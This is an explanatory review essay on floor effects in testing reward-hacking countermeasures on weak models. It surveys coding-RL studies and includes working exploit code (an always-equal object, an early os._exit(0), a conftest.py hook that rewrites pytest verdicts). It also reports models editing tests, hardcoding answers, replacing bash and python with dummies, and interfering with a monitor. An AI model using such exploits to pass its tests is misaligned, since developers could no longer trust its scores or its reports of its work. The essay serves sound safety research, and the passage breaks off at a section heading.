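# Floor effects when reward hacking countermeasures are tested on models too weak to find exploits

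## Background: reward hacking, its countermeasures and floor effects

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success, instead of doing the intended task. It is common when developers train language models to write code, and researchers have proposed several countermeasures. They usually test a countermeasure by training a model with it and counting how often the model still hacks. A low count is evidence for the countermeasure only if the model would have hacked more without it. This is often uncertain for weaker models, because some hacks require more skill or knowledge than they have.

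Suppose a team trains a small model on programming problems and instructs it not to tamper with the tests. The team finds no tampering in 1,000 attempts. It then removes the instruction, retrains the same model from the start, and again finds none in 1,000 attempts. The instruction had nothing to prevent, but without the second run the team would have reported that it worked. Something close to this happens in practice. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, on which Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. When models learn to hack that slowly, almost any countermeasure would appear to work.

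### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

A language model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests that run the model's program on given inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. The code that runs the tests and reports pass or fail is called the test harness. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded code this way, using predefined test cases. For reasoning tasks, the company avoided the main alternative, a second neural network that grades the answers, because it had found such graders prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

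Tests are harder to fool than a learned grader, but a model can fool them too. The harness's verdict is a proxy reward, the score used in training. The true reward is whether the program solves the problem, which training does not measure. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed the gap by running two evaluators on the same submissions. Their "leaky" evaluator used pytest, a standard Python testing tool, and supplied the reward. Their strict evaluator, kept for auditing, loaded the model's code in a separate process, called the function directly and compared its output with the expected answer as text. When the prompt described some exploits to the models, the pass rate on the leaky evaluator rose during training while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero, so nearly all the apparent progress was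 hacking. The strict evaluator also only approximates the true reward, since in another set of runs the Qwen models sometimes passed it by hardcoding, that is, by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

Many of these experiments use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method values each attempt only in relation to the others:

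advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely in future, and attempts with a negative one less likely. Take a group of sixteen, the number DeepSeek-AI used, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If fifteen attempts fail and one passes by means of an exploit, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24. The hack then has an advantage of about 3.9, and each failure about −0.26. An honest solution in the same position would have had exactly the same advantage, since nothing in the formula depends on how an attempt came to pass. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal from that problem disappears. (Many experiments add a small reward for correct formatting, so some signal may remain,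 but it has nothing to do with the tests.)

Reinforcement learning can make a rare exploit common, but only if the model tries it during training. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels, Nanda and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, programming problems in an environment where its answer could overwrite the function that checked it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked in about 79% of attempts at the evaluation problems.

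### Three exploits

Hu and colleagues left their leaky evaluator open to three exploits. Golechha, Black and Bloom built the same three into coding environments at the UK AI Security Institute, as described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Both groups were following an earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic. A toy task illustrates all three exploits. The model has to write a function `add_up` that returns the sum of a list of numbers, and the harness contains the line `assert add_up([2, 3]) == 5`, which raises an error if the comparison is false.

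One exploit is to return an object that counts as equal to everything:

```python
class Anything:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def add_up(numbers):
    return Anything()
```

Python lets a programmer define what `==` means for a new type of object by writing an `__eq__` method. Here the method always returns True, so the comparison with 5 succeeds, as would a comparison with any other value. The trick requires knowing that Python allows this and recognising that the harness will compare the returned object directly. It would fail if the harness first turned the result into text, as the strict evaluator of Hu and colleagues does. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found leading models writing wrapper classes of this kind to pass tests that contradicted the task description, so no honest solution could pass them.

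Another exploit ends the program before the harness has checked anything:

```python
import os

def add_up(numbers):
    os._exit(0)
```

When a program stops, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 conventionally means that nothing went wrong. When the harness calls `add_up`, the process ends immediately, so the comparison with 5 never happens. A harness that checks only the exit code records a pass. The model needs to know this convention and that its code runs in the same process as the tests, but it needs to write only one line and can ignore the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) includes a near-identical example in its model's prompt, in which a function that should check whether one list contains another only exits with code 0.

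With the last of the three, the tests run and fail, and the model's code changes the report afterwards. Pytest automatically loads any file called `conftest.py` that it finds beside the tests. Programmers use such files for legitimate settings, and functions inside them, known as hooks, can step in at fixed points of the test run:

```python
# conftest.py
import pytest

@pytest.hookimpl(hookwrapper=True)
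def pytest_runtest_makereport():
    result = yield
    result.get_result().outcome = "passed"
```

Pytest creates a report after each test, and this hook then changes the report's verdict to "passed". To use this exploit, the model must know pytest's internals, including the names of the file and the hook. It must also be able to submit a second file alongside its answer, and the hook has to run without errors. A model with only a vague idea that test reports can be changed will produce a file that does nothing, and it will get the same reward as for any other failed attempt.

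Searching for suspicious code overcounts hacks, since it also catches exploits that never ran or that made no difference because the answer was right anyway. A pass on the leaky evaluator with a failure on the strict one is better evidence, but the strict evaluator may reject a submission for an unrelated reason. Hu and colleagues therefore counted a submission as a hack only if its code contained one of the three exploits and it passed the leaky evaluator but failed the strict one. They checked 400 of these submissions by hand (200 with an early exit and 200 with a patched report), and all 400 were hacks. The hack rate is the share of attempts that count as hacks, and it can differ greatly depending on whether the denominator is all submissions or only passing ones.

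### Countermeasures

A countermeasure can change the training, the prompt or the environment. The main kinds are these:

- Penalising detected hacks: a monitor, which may be a program or another model, flags hacks, and the training takes reward away from them.
- Screening: a monitor flags hacks, and the training leaves those attempts out, so that the model learns nothing from them.
- Instructions not to cheat: the prompt forbids tampering with the tests, or hacking in general.
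- Inoculation prompting: the prompt allows or even requests hacking during training, and the developers remove that text at test time.
- Cleaning the training data: developers delete examples of hacking from the material that the model learns from.
- Closing the loophole: developers repair the environment so that the exploit no longer earns reward.

Penalties and screening can act only on hacks that have already happened. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, the hack rate after training was 79% with neither countermeasure, but about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening when the monitor was always right. If the model never hacks during a run, a monitor that is always right never flags anything, and training with the countermeasure is identical to training without it. This would be visible in the monitor's records. An instruction not to cheat is present in every attempt, so there is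 no comparable record of the hacks it stopped, and its effect has to be measured against runs without the instruction. Hu and colleagues made this comparison and found that prohibitions in the prompt delayed hacking during training and modestly reduced it, but did not prevent it.

Inoculation prompting is unusual among countermeasures because it needs the model to hack during training. The idea is that a model given permission to hack will associate hacking with the permission, and stop when the permission is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked in nearly 100% of attempts while the inoculating sentence was in the prompt, and almost never once it was removed. Wong and colleagues found that the method gave only modest protection, and that results varied considerably between runs. Inoculation prompting is also meant to prevent emergent misalignment, the term researchers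 use when models that learn to hack sometimes go on to behave badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny found that it largely prevented this in models that had learned to hack. Neither effect can be tested on a model that does not hack even with permission.

When developers know of a loophole, closing it is often the obvious answer, but doing so can also hurt legitimate performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved most of the legitimate performance and stopped the models from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from redefining equality to pass.

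### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when many scores are at or near the lowest value a test can give, so the test cannot distinguish between them or register a further drop. Suppose a school uses an exam on quadratic equations to judge a remedial course for pupils who struggle with fractions. Every pupil scores zero before and after the course, even if they learned a great deal about fractions. SCOPE's *It is time to examine low performance in learning assessments* explains that when a large share of learners score zero on national and international school tests, it is difficult to tell whether programmes meant to help them are working.

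Medical researchers encounter floor effects when they measure how patients change during treatment. *Measurement properties of the Western Ontario Shoulder Instability Index in Dutch patients*, which examines a questionnaire for people with unstable shoulders, counts a floor effect as present when more than 15% of patients have the lowest possible score. A patient who has that score before treatment cannot score lower afterwards. The study also covers scores near the limit. If a score is closer to the limit than the measurement error, any further change towards the limit cannot be distinguished from noise. Similarly, if a model's hack rate is 0.09%, it would take a very large number of attempts to distinguish a countermeasure that removed every hack from one that did nothing.

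The comparison with the exam is imperfect in two ways. First, the exam hides real differences in what the pupils know, whereas a hack rate of zero may accurately record what the model did. *Floor and ceiling effects* (Haqiqatkhah, 2025) describes a closer case, in which scores for negative emotions pile up at the bottom of the scale because healthy people have few such emotions to report. Second, the floor in the exam makes a good course look useless because low marks are a bad result, but a floor in hack rates can make a useless countermeasure look perfect because low hack rates are a good result. An excellent countermeasure tested on the same model would look no better.

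A countermeasure's measurable benefit is limited by how much a model hacks without it. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible tasks under a loosely worded prompt and on 1% under a strict one. The effect of the strict wording was clear because the rate under the loose prompt was so high. Hu and colleagues took models that had not learned to hack, showed them passing code from another model, much of which contained the patched-report exploit, and counted how often they copied it. After seeing ten pieces of code, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in about 85% of its submissions, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in none. Any countermeasure tested only on the Qwen model would have scored perfectly. GPT-5.5, a far more capable model, also stayed below 1%, so a rate near zero does not by itself show that a model is too weak to hack, since it may be able to hack but not do so.

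The hack rate with a countermeasure should therefore be compared with the unmitigated hack rate, which is the rate for the same model, tasks and training without the countermeasure. When the unmitigated rate is close to zero, researchers have to find out whether the model could not find the exploit, could not carry it out or did not use it, and whether changing the experiment would produce hacking for the countermeasure to prevent. They also have to ask how much even a real success on a weaker model shows about a stronger model that can find exploits the weaker one never tried.

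## What has to happen before a flaw in the reward is exploited

For a model to exploit a flaw in a test harness on a given attempt, the flaw must be present in that task, and the model must notice it, be able to write a working exploit, and use that exploit. A hack rate of zero means that at least one of these conditions failed on each attempt, but we can't tell from the rate which one.

### A chain of conditions

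The hack rate, as a share of all attempts, is a product of conditional probabilities (the vertical bar means "given that"):

hack rate = P(open) × P(notices | open) × P(able | open, notices) × P(uses it | open, notices, able)

The patched-report exploit, for example, is available only if the model can submit a second file. To notice it, the model must realise that pytest will load a `conftest.py` file, and to carry it out, the model must write a working hook. A model that could do all this may still write an honest solution.

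Suppose two models each notice the flaw in 90% of their attempts. The first can never write a working hook. The second could write one nine times out of ten but never tries. Both have a hack rate of zero, because the rate is the product of the chances of noticing the flaw, trying to exploit it and succeeding, and each model has a zero among those three. If the researchers ask both models to hack and both always try, the first model's rate stays at zero, while the second's rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

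For reinforcement learning to make a hack more common, the hack must also score higher than the model's other attempts at the same problem. This adds a factor:

share of attempts that training reinforces as hacks = hack rate × P(scores above the group's average | hack)

Countermeasures act on different factors. Closing the loophole sets P(open) to zero. An instruction not to cheat can only affect whether a model uses an exploit it is able to use, so testing the instruction on a model without that ability doesn't measure whether the instruction works. Penalties and screening change what training reinforces.

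The chain leaves out the possibility that a model can pass a flawed test by accident. Training reinforces an accidental pass exactly as it would a deliberate one. *Physics of RL*, a simplified mathematical account of such training, makes the general point that a model can learn actions that earn high reward without ever representing the concept of reward.

### The chance that a rare exploit turns up

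Training can directly reinforce an exploit only after the model has tried it. If each rollout contains the exploit with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that none of N rollouts contains it is (1 − p)^N, and

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The small model in *Steering RL Training* hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts before training. It made 256 attempts per training step (16 at each of 16 problems), so at that rate a step would contain 0.23 hacking attempts on average and have a 21% chance of containing at least one. Over ten steps, that chance rises to 90%. Some of these hacking attempts would have failed, so the first successful hack probably took a little longer.

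A run of 200 steps contains 51,200 rollouts. The table shows what happens with rarer exploits, assuming their probability doesn't change until the model first tries them.

| Probability per rollout | At least one in a step | At least one in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 21% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.026% | 5% |

Between one in ten thousand and one in a million, discovery goes from nearly certain to unlikely. A researcher who sampled the untrained model a thousand times would probably see no hacks at either rate. (Importance sampling, which makes rare behaviour more frequent and then corrects for having done so, can estimate such rates with far fewer samples.)

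Whether a model is too weak to find an exploit therefore depends partly on how long training lasts. A developer would need about 3 million rollouts, or 11,700 steps of this size, for a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs once in a million rollouts. An exploit that never appears in a short academic experiment could well appear when a company trains the same model for much longer.

The formula also assumes that the exploit is equally likely on every problem, which is seldom true. Suppose the average rate is still 0.09%, but all the hacks come from 1% of the problems, where the model hacks in 9% of attempts. The average number of hacks per step is unchanged, but they are concentrated in fewer steps, so the chance that a step contains any falls from 21% to about 12%. The first hack then tends to come later, and there are often others in the same group.

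### How training amplifies a hack

Once a hack has appeared, its effect on the model depends on how the other attempts in its group went. With rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO formula for the advantage becomes simpler. If a share q of the group passes, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so every passing attempt has the advantage

(1 − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) ÷ q)

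For a lone hack among fifteen failures, this gives the same 3.9 as before. If seven honest attempts also pass, q is one half and the hack's advantage falls to 1. With fourteen honest passes and one failure it is 0.26, and if every attempt passes it is zero. Each honest pass gets the same advantage as the hack, so in the group with seven honest passes, training pushes the model towards honest solutions seven times for every push towards the hack.

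Hacks spread most easily on problems that the model cannot solve. Weaker models fail more problems, so they would gain more from a working exploit, but they are also less likely to produce one. A stronger model could hack easy tasks but would gain little by doing so. Either situation can produce a hack rate near zero.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from an AI alignment research group, follows this process over a whole training run in a simplified setting. The simulated model has three options. It can fail, which earns nothing. It can try honestly, which works 80% of the time and so earns 0.8 on average. Or it can hack, which always earns 1. Each step changes the strength of an option by an amount proportional to its advantage multiplied by the probability that the model samples it. (Here the advantage is just the option's reward minus the average.)

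Suppose such a model starts by hacking in 1% of attempts, trying honestly in 30% and failing in the rest. The average reward is 0.25. The push towards hacking is 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, and the push towards honest attempts is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165, which is 22 times as large. Honest attempts therefore become more common first, even though hacking earns a higher reward. But once the model tries honestly in 99% of attempts and hacks in 1%, the average reward is about 0.8. The reward for an honest attempt is now just below the average, so only hacking continues to become more common. In Geodesic's smooth version of the model, which has no random sampling, hacking always takes over eventually, and a low starting probability only delays this.

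When the number of rollouts is limited, the push towards hacking depends on the share of rollouts that contain the hack rather than on the hack's probability. If no rollout contains it, there is no push. Geodesic found that some simulated runs from the same starting point ended in honest work and others in hacking, depending on which options the model happened to sample in the first few steps. The group stresses that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way, but the simulations still give good reasons to test a countermeasure in several runs, each long enough for the model to find the hack. The model in *Steering RL Training* needed 80 to 100 steps to find its loophole, so a researcher who stopped at step 50 would have seen very little hacking with or without a countermeasure.

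### Why traits spread during training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact equation for how any trait of a model's outputs changes in one training step. It turned out to be the Price equation, with which biologists track a trait's average in a population as natural selection acts on it. For a trait that one can read off the output, the equation is

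change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s

Here s measures how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that attempt's probability. A trait becomes more common when the attempts that show it gain more probability than the others. If the trait is hacking, s is 1 for a hack and 0 for anything else, and the covariance can be written out:

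change in hack rate = h × (1 − h) × (a − b)

where h is the current hack rate, a is the average of ω over hacks and b is its average over all other attempts. The difference a − b measures how strongly the step favours hacking. If h is zero the change is also zero, however large a reward a hack would have earned. Soubki and colleagues checked the equation on a small simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Traits that went along with high reward became more common, but a trait that none of the responses showed could not change at all.

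The same equation explains why hacking can stay rare for a long time and then seem to appear suddenly. If each step raises the odds of hacking by 10%, starting from a rate of 0.09%, the rate is only about 4% after 40 steps, but it reaches 50% after 74 and passes 90% by step 100. At the same growth rate, a one-in-a-million exploit would theoretically reach 50% in 145 steps. But in a real run of that length, the exploit would most likely never occur, so training would have no instance of it to reinforce.

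Real language models complicate this, because training on one kind of output also shifts the probability of related ones. Soubki and colleagues call a trait "hitchhiking" when it spreads although the reward does not target it. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for right answers, but the prompt included another person's suggested answer. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. This isn't quite reward hacking, since the training answers that earned reward were correct. But the shortcut needs almost no skill, and the model learned it within 100 steps. Something similar may explain why some hacking survived perfect screening in *Steering RL Training*, where correct answers that also tried to overwrite the tests stayed in the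 training data.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) also examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes the training pressures behind such changes as measurable quantities. The team verified the framework on several models and training set-ups. They argue that if developers know which pressure makes a bad trait more common, they can design a countermeasure against the cause. For tests on weak models, this suggests measuring the pressure towards hacking as well as the final hack rate, since the rate could stay low either because training never favoured hacking or because the model never hacked.

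*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on which van der Weij gave feedback, considers what happens when a model trains on many kinds of task at once. It divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it just does the task. Which kind takes over depends on three quantities: the skill gap (how much more the reward-focused attempts earn at the start), learnability (how quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice), and transfer (how far learning on one task carries over to others). If reward-focused reasoning transfers well enough and the training is varied enough, it can take over even from a very low starting probability.

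A model that often thinks about how its grader works is presumably more likely to notice flaws it has never exploited. In that case, what the model learns on one task could raise the probability of an exploit on another, and a calculation with a fixed p would underestimate the risk. An experiment with one narrow set of coding problems would miss this effect. However, the post describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic, and its predictions need to be tested in experiments before anyone relies on them.

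### Unable or unwilling

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran into the problem of a missing step while building djinn, a testbed for countermeasures. Djinn has a separate flawed checker for each of its 26 types of exploit, as well as a secure checker that shows whether a program really solves the problem. Some of the exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. Others were difficult for the best open coding models of the time. In one of these, the checker works out the expected answer from the same input that it gave to the model's program, so the program can change the input to a case with a known answer. EleutherAI also put hints into the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, so a model could, at least in principle, work out every exploit from the information it was given.

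The team trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in this environment. It tried giving the models a single attempt or a second attempt with feedback on the first, and it varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. The team measured hacking by the gap between the scores from the flawed and secure checkers. In one run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that overstated the hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed by testing too few cases.

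Models do not always learn exploits this slowly. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained on four "vulnerability games", which had flaws such as a proxy metric or a way to tamper with the reward, often learned to exploit them without being told to. EleutherAI's result might therefore have been due to the exploits, the models or the training, and more runs of the same kind would not have shown which.

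The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train several models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35%. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

The two models were thus about equally able to hack, but differed greatly in how often they did so unasked. If the rate with the request shows what a model can do, GPT-OSS 20B hacked unasked about five times for every seven it could have, and Qwen 3 32B less than once. Without the request, a countermeasure could have lowered the hack rate by at most five percentage points on the Qwen model, compared with 25 on the GPT-OSS model.

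Qwen 3 32B may have noticed exploits and passed over them, or it may not have noticed them while working on the problem. Asking the model to look for exploits doesn't settle which, because the request may change its willingness but also tells it that there is something to find. Researchers could instead describe the flaw without asking the model to use it. If the hack rate stayed low, unwillingness would be the better explanation. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen family's weaker tendency to hack also explains the slow reinforcement learning, but it presents this as speculation, and the models in the two experiments differed in size.

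Qwen 3 4B, the smallest model in the comparison, failed to find many types of exploit, and the team decided that it was not capable enough to study further. Its honest attempts at correct programs also tended to fail on unusual inputs, which gave it a high pass rate on the exploit that relies on inadequate tests. Counting every such pass as a hack would have overstated the model's ability to find exploits.

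Yet Qwen 3 4B learned to overwrite its tests in *Steering RL Training*. There, it only had to define a function whose name appeared in the prompt, whereas some exploits in djinn require working out how a checker handles its inputs. The same model can be capable enough for one exploit but not for another, so researchers need to check the chain separately for each exploit that a countermeasure should prevent.

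## Which exploits appear only in more capable models

There is good evidence that some exploits have a capability threshold, a level of ability below which a model does not find the exploit or cannot carry it out. But ability explains less about how often models hack than one might expect.

### Early evidence from simulated environments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for thresholds in systems much simpler than today's language models. They trained neural networks from scratch on four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, trained the networks on them and measured the true rewards separately.

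The team made the networks more capable in four ways. It increased their parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. It also trained the Riverraid players for longer, let the traffic controllers adjust acceleration in finer steps, and gave the epidemic planners more accurate information by testing more of the population for infection.

In one traffic task, the network controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a side road. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars before the merge. The much heavier highway traffic then no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the stopped cars made no progress. A small network could presumably stop a car too, so size probably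 mattered for finding the strategy rather than carrying it out.

More capable networks earned a lower true reward under five of the nine proxy rewards. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition. They warned that extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted these drops. In the traffic task, the small networks did not stop cars, so testing a countermeasure only on them could not have shown whether it prevents that exploit.

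But greater ability often did no harm. In Riverraid, one proxy reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and so scored more points. Whether a more capable system hacks more depends on whether exploiting the flaw in its reward gains it anything that the intended behaviour does not.

### Three model sizes and three coding exploits

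Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report the most direct test on language models in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with the same reinforcement learning in a coding environment that could be exploited with the always-equal object, the early exit and the patched report. The models saw only the problem statements, with no hint that exploits existed. An attempt counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of the complete ones.

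| Parameters | Hack rate after training | Recognition of hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 48% | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 65% | 0.78 |

The last column comes from a separate measurement. The researchers showed each model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test harness would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. The score is the share of hacks for which two other language models judged the model's answers to all three questions clear and specific.

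These results fit a threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but three model sizes are too few to show how sharp it is. The threshold may also differ between exploits, since an early exit takes one line of code and a patched report takes a working pytest hook. A countermeasure could lower the hack rate by up to 65 percentage points in the largest model, but by at most 8 in the smallest.

A model can also cross a threshold during training. The 14-billion-parameter model began to judge whether solutions were correct at about step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at about step 47, and to explain exploits at about step 103. Its hack rate first reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. At step 110, the model would have seemed to hack rarely, although it could already explain how some hacks worked.

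An apparent threshold may also be only a delay. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* examined a loophole in which a hint gave away the answer. In the 2025 experiments, harder versions of the loophole replaced the answer with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took more training steps to exploit these versions, but they eventually reached almost full reward on all of them.

### ImpossibleBench

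ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, measured which exploits leading models already used in 2025, rather than which ones a model can learn in training experiments. The researchers took 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which require a model to repair real software projects. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the task descriptions. For SWE-bench, they discarded any changed test that the original repair or the unrepaired program still passed.

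The researchers changed the tests in two ways. In the toy example, where `add_up([2, 3])` should return 5, a "one-off" change would make the test expect 6 instead. A "conflicting" change would keep the test that expects 5 and add another that expects 6. A program written without cheating fails in both cases, so the researchers could count every pass as a hack without judging the model's code.

They found four kinds of exploit:

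- Editing the tests, for example by changing the 6 back to a 5.
- Overloading operators, as with the always-equal object, which passes both conflicting tests.
- Recording state, for example by counting calls to the function and returning 5 the first time and 6 the second.
- Special-casing, for example by recognising the list [2, 3] and returning 6. In the toy example this passes the one-off test but cannot by itself pass both conflicting ones.

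The models could read and edit the tests in the SWE-bench tasks, and could submit several times with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Even so, GPT-5 hacked 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 hacked 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 hacked 49%.

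On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's hacking rate was only 2.9%. The models had no tools in that setting, so they could not edit the test file, which probably explains part of the difference. A researcher who used only these problems might have thought that GPT-5 hardly ever hacks.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally hack more. They also found that models hacked more often on SWE-bench tasks whose original versions were easy, and suggested that a model may need to understand a codebase before it can cheat. This pattern supports the idea that hacking requires ability, even when the exploit is simple.

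Some of the passes in ImpossibleBench may be misguided repairs, since a model may edit a contradictory test to fix it and openly report the change. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and avoids obviously broken tests. The instruction not to modify tests weakens the objection, because a model that edits them anyway has at least disobeyed.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds of exploit in more than 14% of their hacks, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the oldest of the Claude models, also found a subtler exploit. It once wrote a database function that recognised a particular test, counted its calls and returned a different name the second time. The Claude models may therefore have preferred editing tests when they could, rather than being incapable of subtler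 exploits.

### The same countermeasure on different models

Read-only tests block only the first of these four exploits, editing the tests, so their measured effect depends on which exploits a model uses. Suppose models A and B both hack in 50% of attempts, and edited tests make up 80% of A's hacks but only 40% of B's. If neither model changes its other behaviour, read-only tests reduce A's hack rate to 10% and B's to 30%. Zhong and colleagues found read-only tests particularly effective on Claude Opus 4.1, which hacked mainly by editing tests.

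This is a floor effect for individual exploits. Model A's unmitigated hack rate is well above zero, so there appears to be plenty of hacking for the countermeasure to prevent. But A rarely overloads operators, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the experiment about whether a countermeasure would stop a model that does so often. The unmitigated rate of each exploit they want to draw conclusions about has to be high enough.

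The calculation also depends on a model not switching to another exploit when one is blocked. Beigi and colleagues tested this by copying their 14-billion-parameter model partway through training, when its hack rate was about 40%, and closing two of the three exploits for each copy. After 60 more steps, the copies had shifted to the exploit left open, using it in 61% of attempts when it was the always-equal object, 54% when it was the patched report and 49% when it was the early exit. A model that could learn only one of the three exploits would have had nothing to switch to, and closing that exploit would have looked like a complete solution.

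Other countermeasures in ImpossibleBench also worked better on some models than on others. GPT-5 and o3 hacked the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems about equally often under loose wording, but the strict prompt almost stopped GPT-5 while o3 still hacked 33% of the time. When the researchers let models end a SWE-bench task by asking for human help, the hack rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. All three models are capable, so these differences are unlikely to come from a lack of ability. A developer who tested only Opus 4.1 would have favoured read-only tests over the option to ask for help, and one who tested only GPT-5 might well have chosen the reverse.

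### Exploits that large models found on their own

ImpossibleBench did not train its models. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on varied coding environments with flawed rewards. They did not tell the models that exploits existed, but they ordered the tasks to encourage exploration.

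The models overwrote tests, read the expected outputs from files, ended programs early and returned objects that compare as equal to anything. They also did calculations before a timer started, and created files named after standard Python modules so that Python would load those files instead. One model, asked to write a compression algorithm, saved the uncompressed data in a separate file and returned a short string. Its decompressor then read the file.

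The most striking exploit changed the system on which the tests ran. The researchers had built one environment so that no single exploit would work on every task. Its tests varied, but each was a command that exited with code 0 if the model had succeeded. Both models learned to replace `bash` and `python`, the programs that ran these commands, with dummies that always exited with code 0. This applies the early exit to the programs that run the tests, so it defeats every test that relies on them. To find it, a model had to work out what the different tests had in common.

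During training, GPT-OSS 120b mostly overwrote test files or returned expected outputs that it had read, and Kimi K2.5 mostly hardcoded answers. Yudelson and Ivanov think that replacing the programs might have become the most common exploit in a longer run.

The models also missed exploits that the researchers thought obvious. In unfamiliar environments, they often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with. In a maze task, models rarely searched the files for the function that computed their reward, but when they did, they exploited the flaw. Kimi K2.5 never found an exploit in one of the training environments, which used real software projects. The researchers suggest several reasons, including too little training and a small penalty for long answers. Kimi K2.5 had also hacked less to begin with and was harder to train. Even a large model can therefore have a hack rate near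 zero on a particular exploit.

The experiment included no small models, so it can't establish that the exploits require a large one. Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model also learned, without any hints, to return always-equal objects. Replacing `bash` seems more likely to need a strong model, but testing this would require training smaller models in the same environment.

Neither model developed broad misalignment. In six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and pretending to share their developers' goals, misbehaviour was close to zero before and after training. The exception was that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with a monitor, but it had also done this before training. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt partway through training that strongly forbade hacking. The hack rate fell for a while and then recovered, and results on the misalignment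 tests barely changed.

These results could mislead someone testing a countermeasure against emergent misalignment. The models hacked often, so they might seem suitable for the test, but they showed almost no broad misalignment for the countermeasure to prevent. A high hack rate rules out a floor effect only in the hack rate itself.

### Weaker models that appear to hack more

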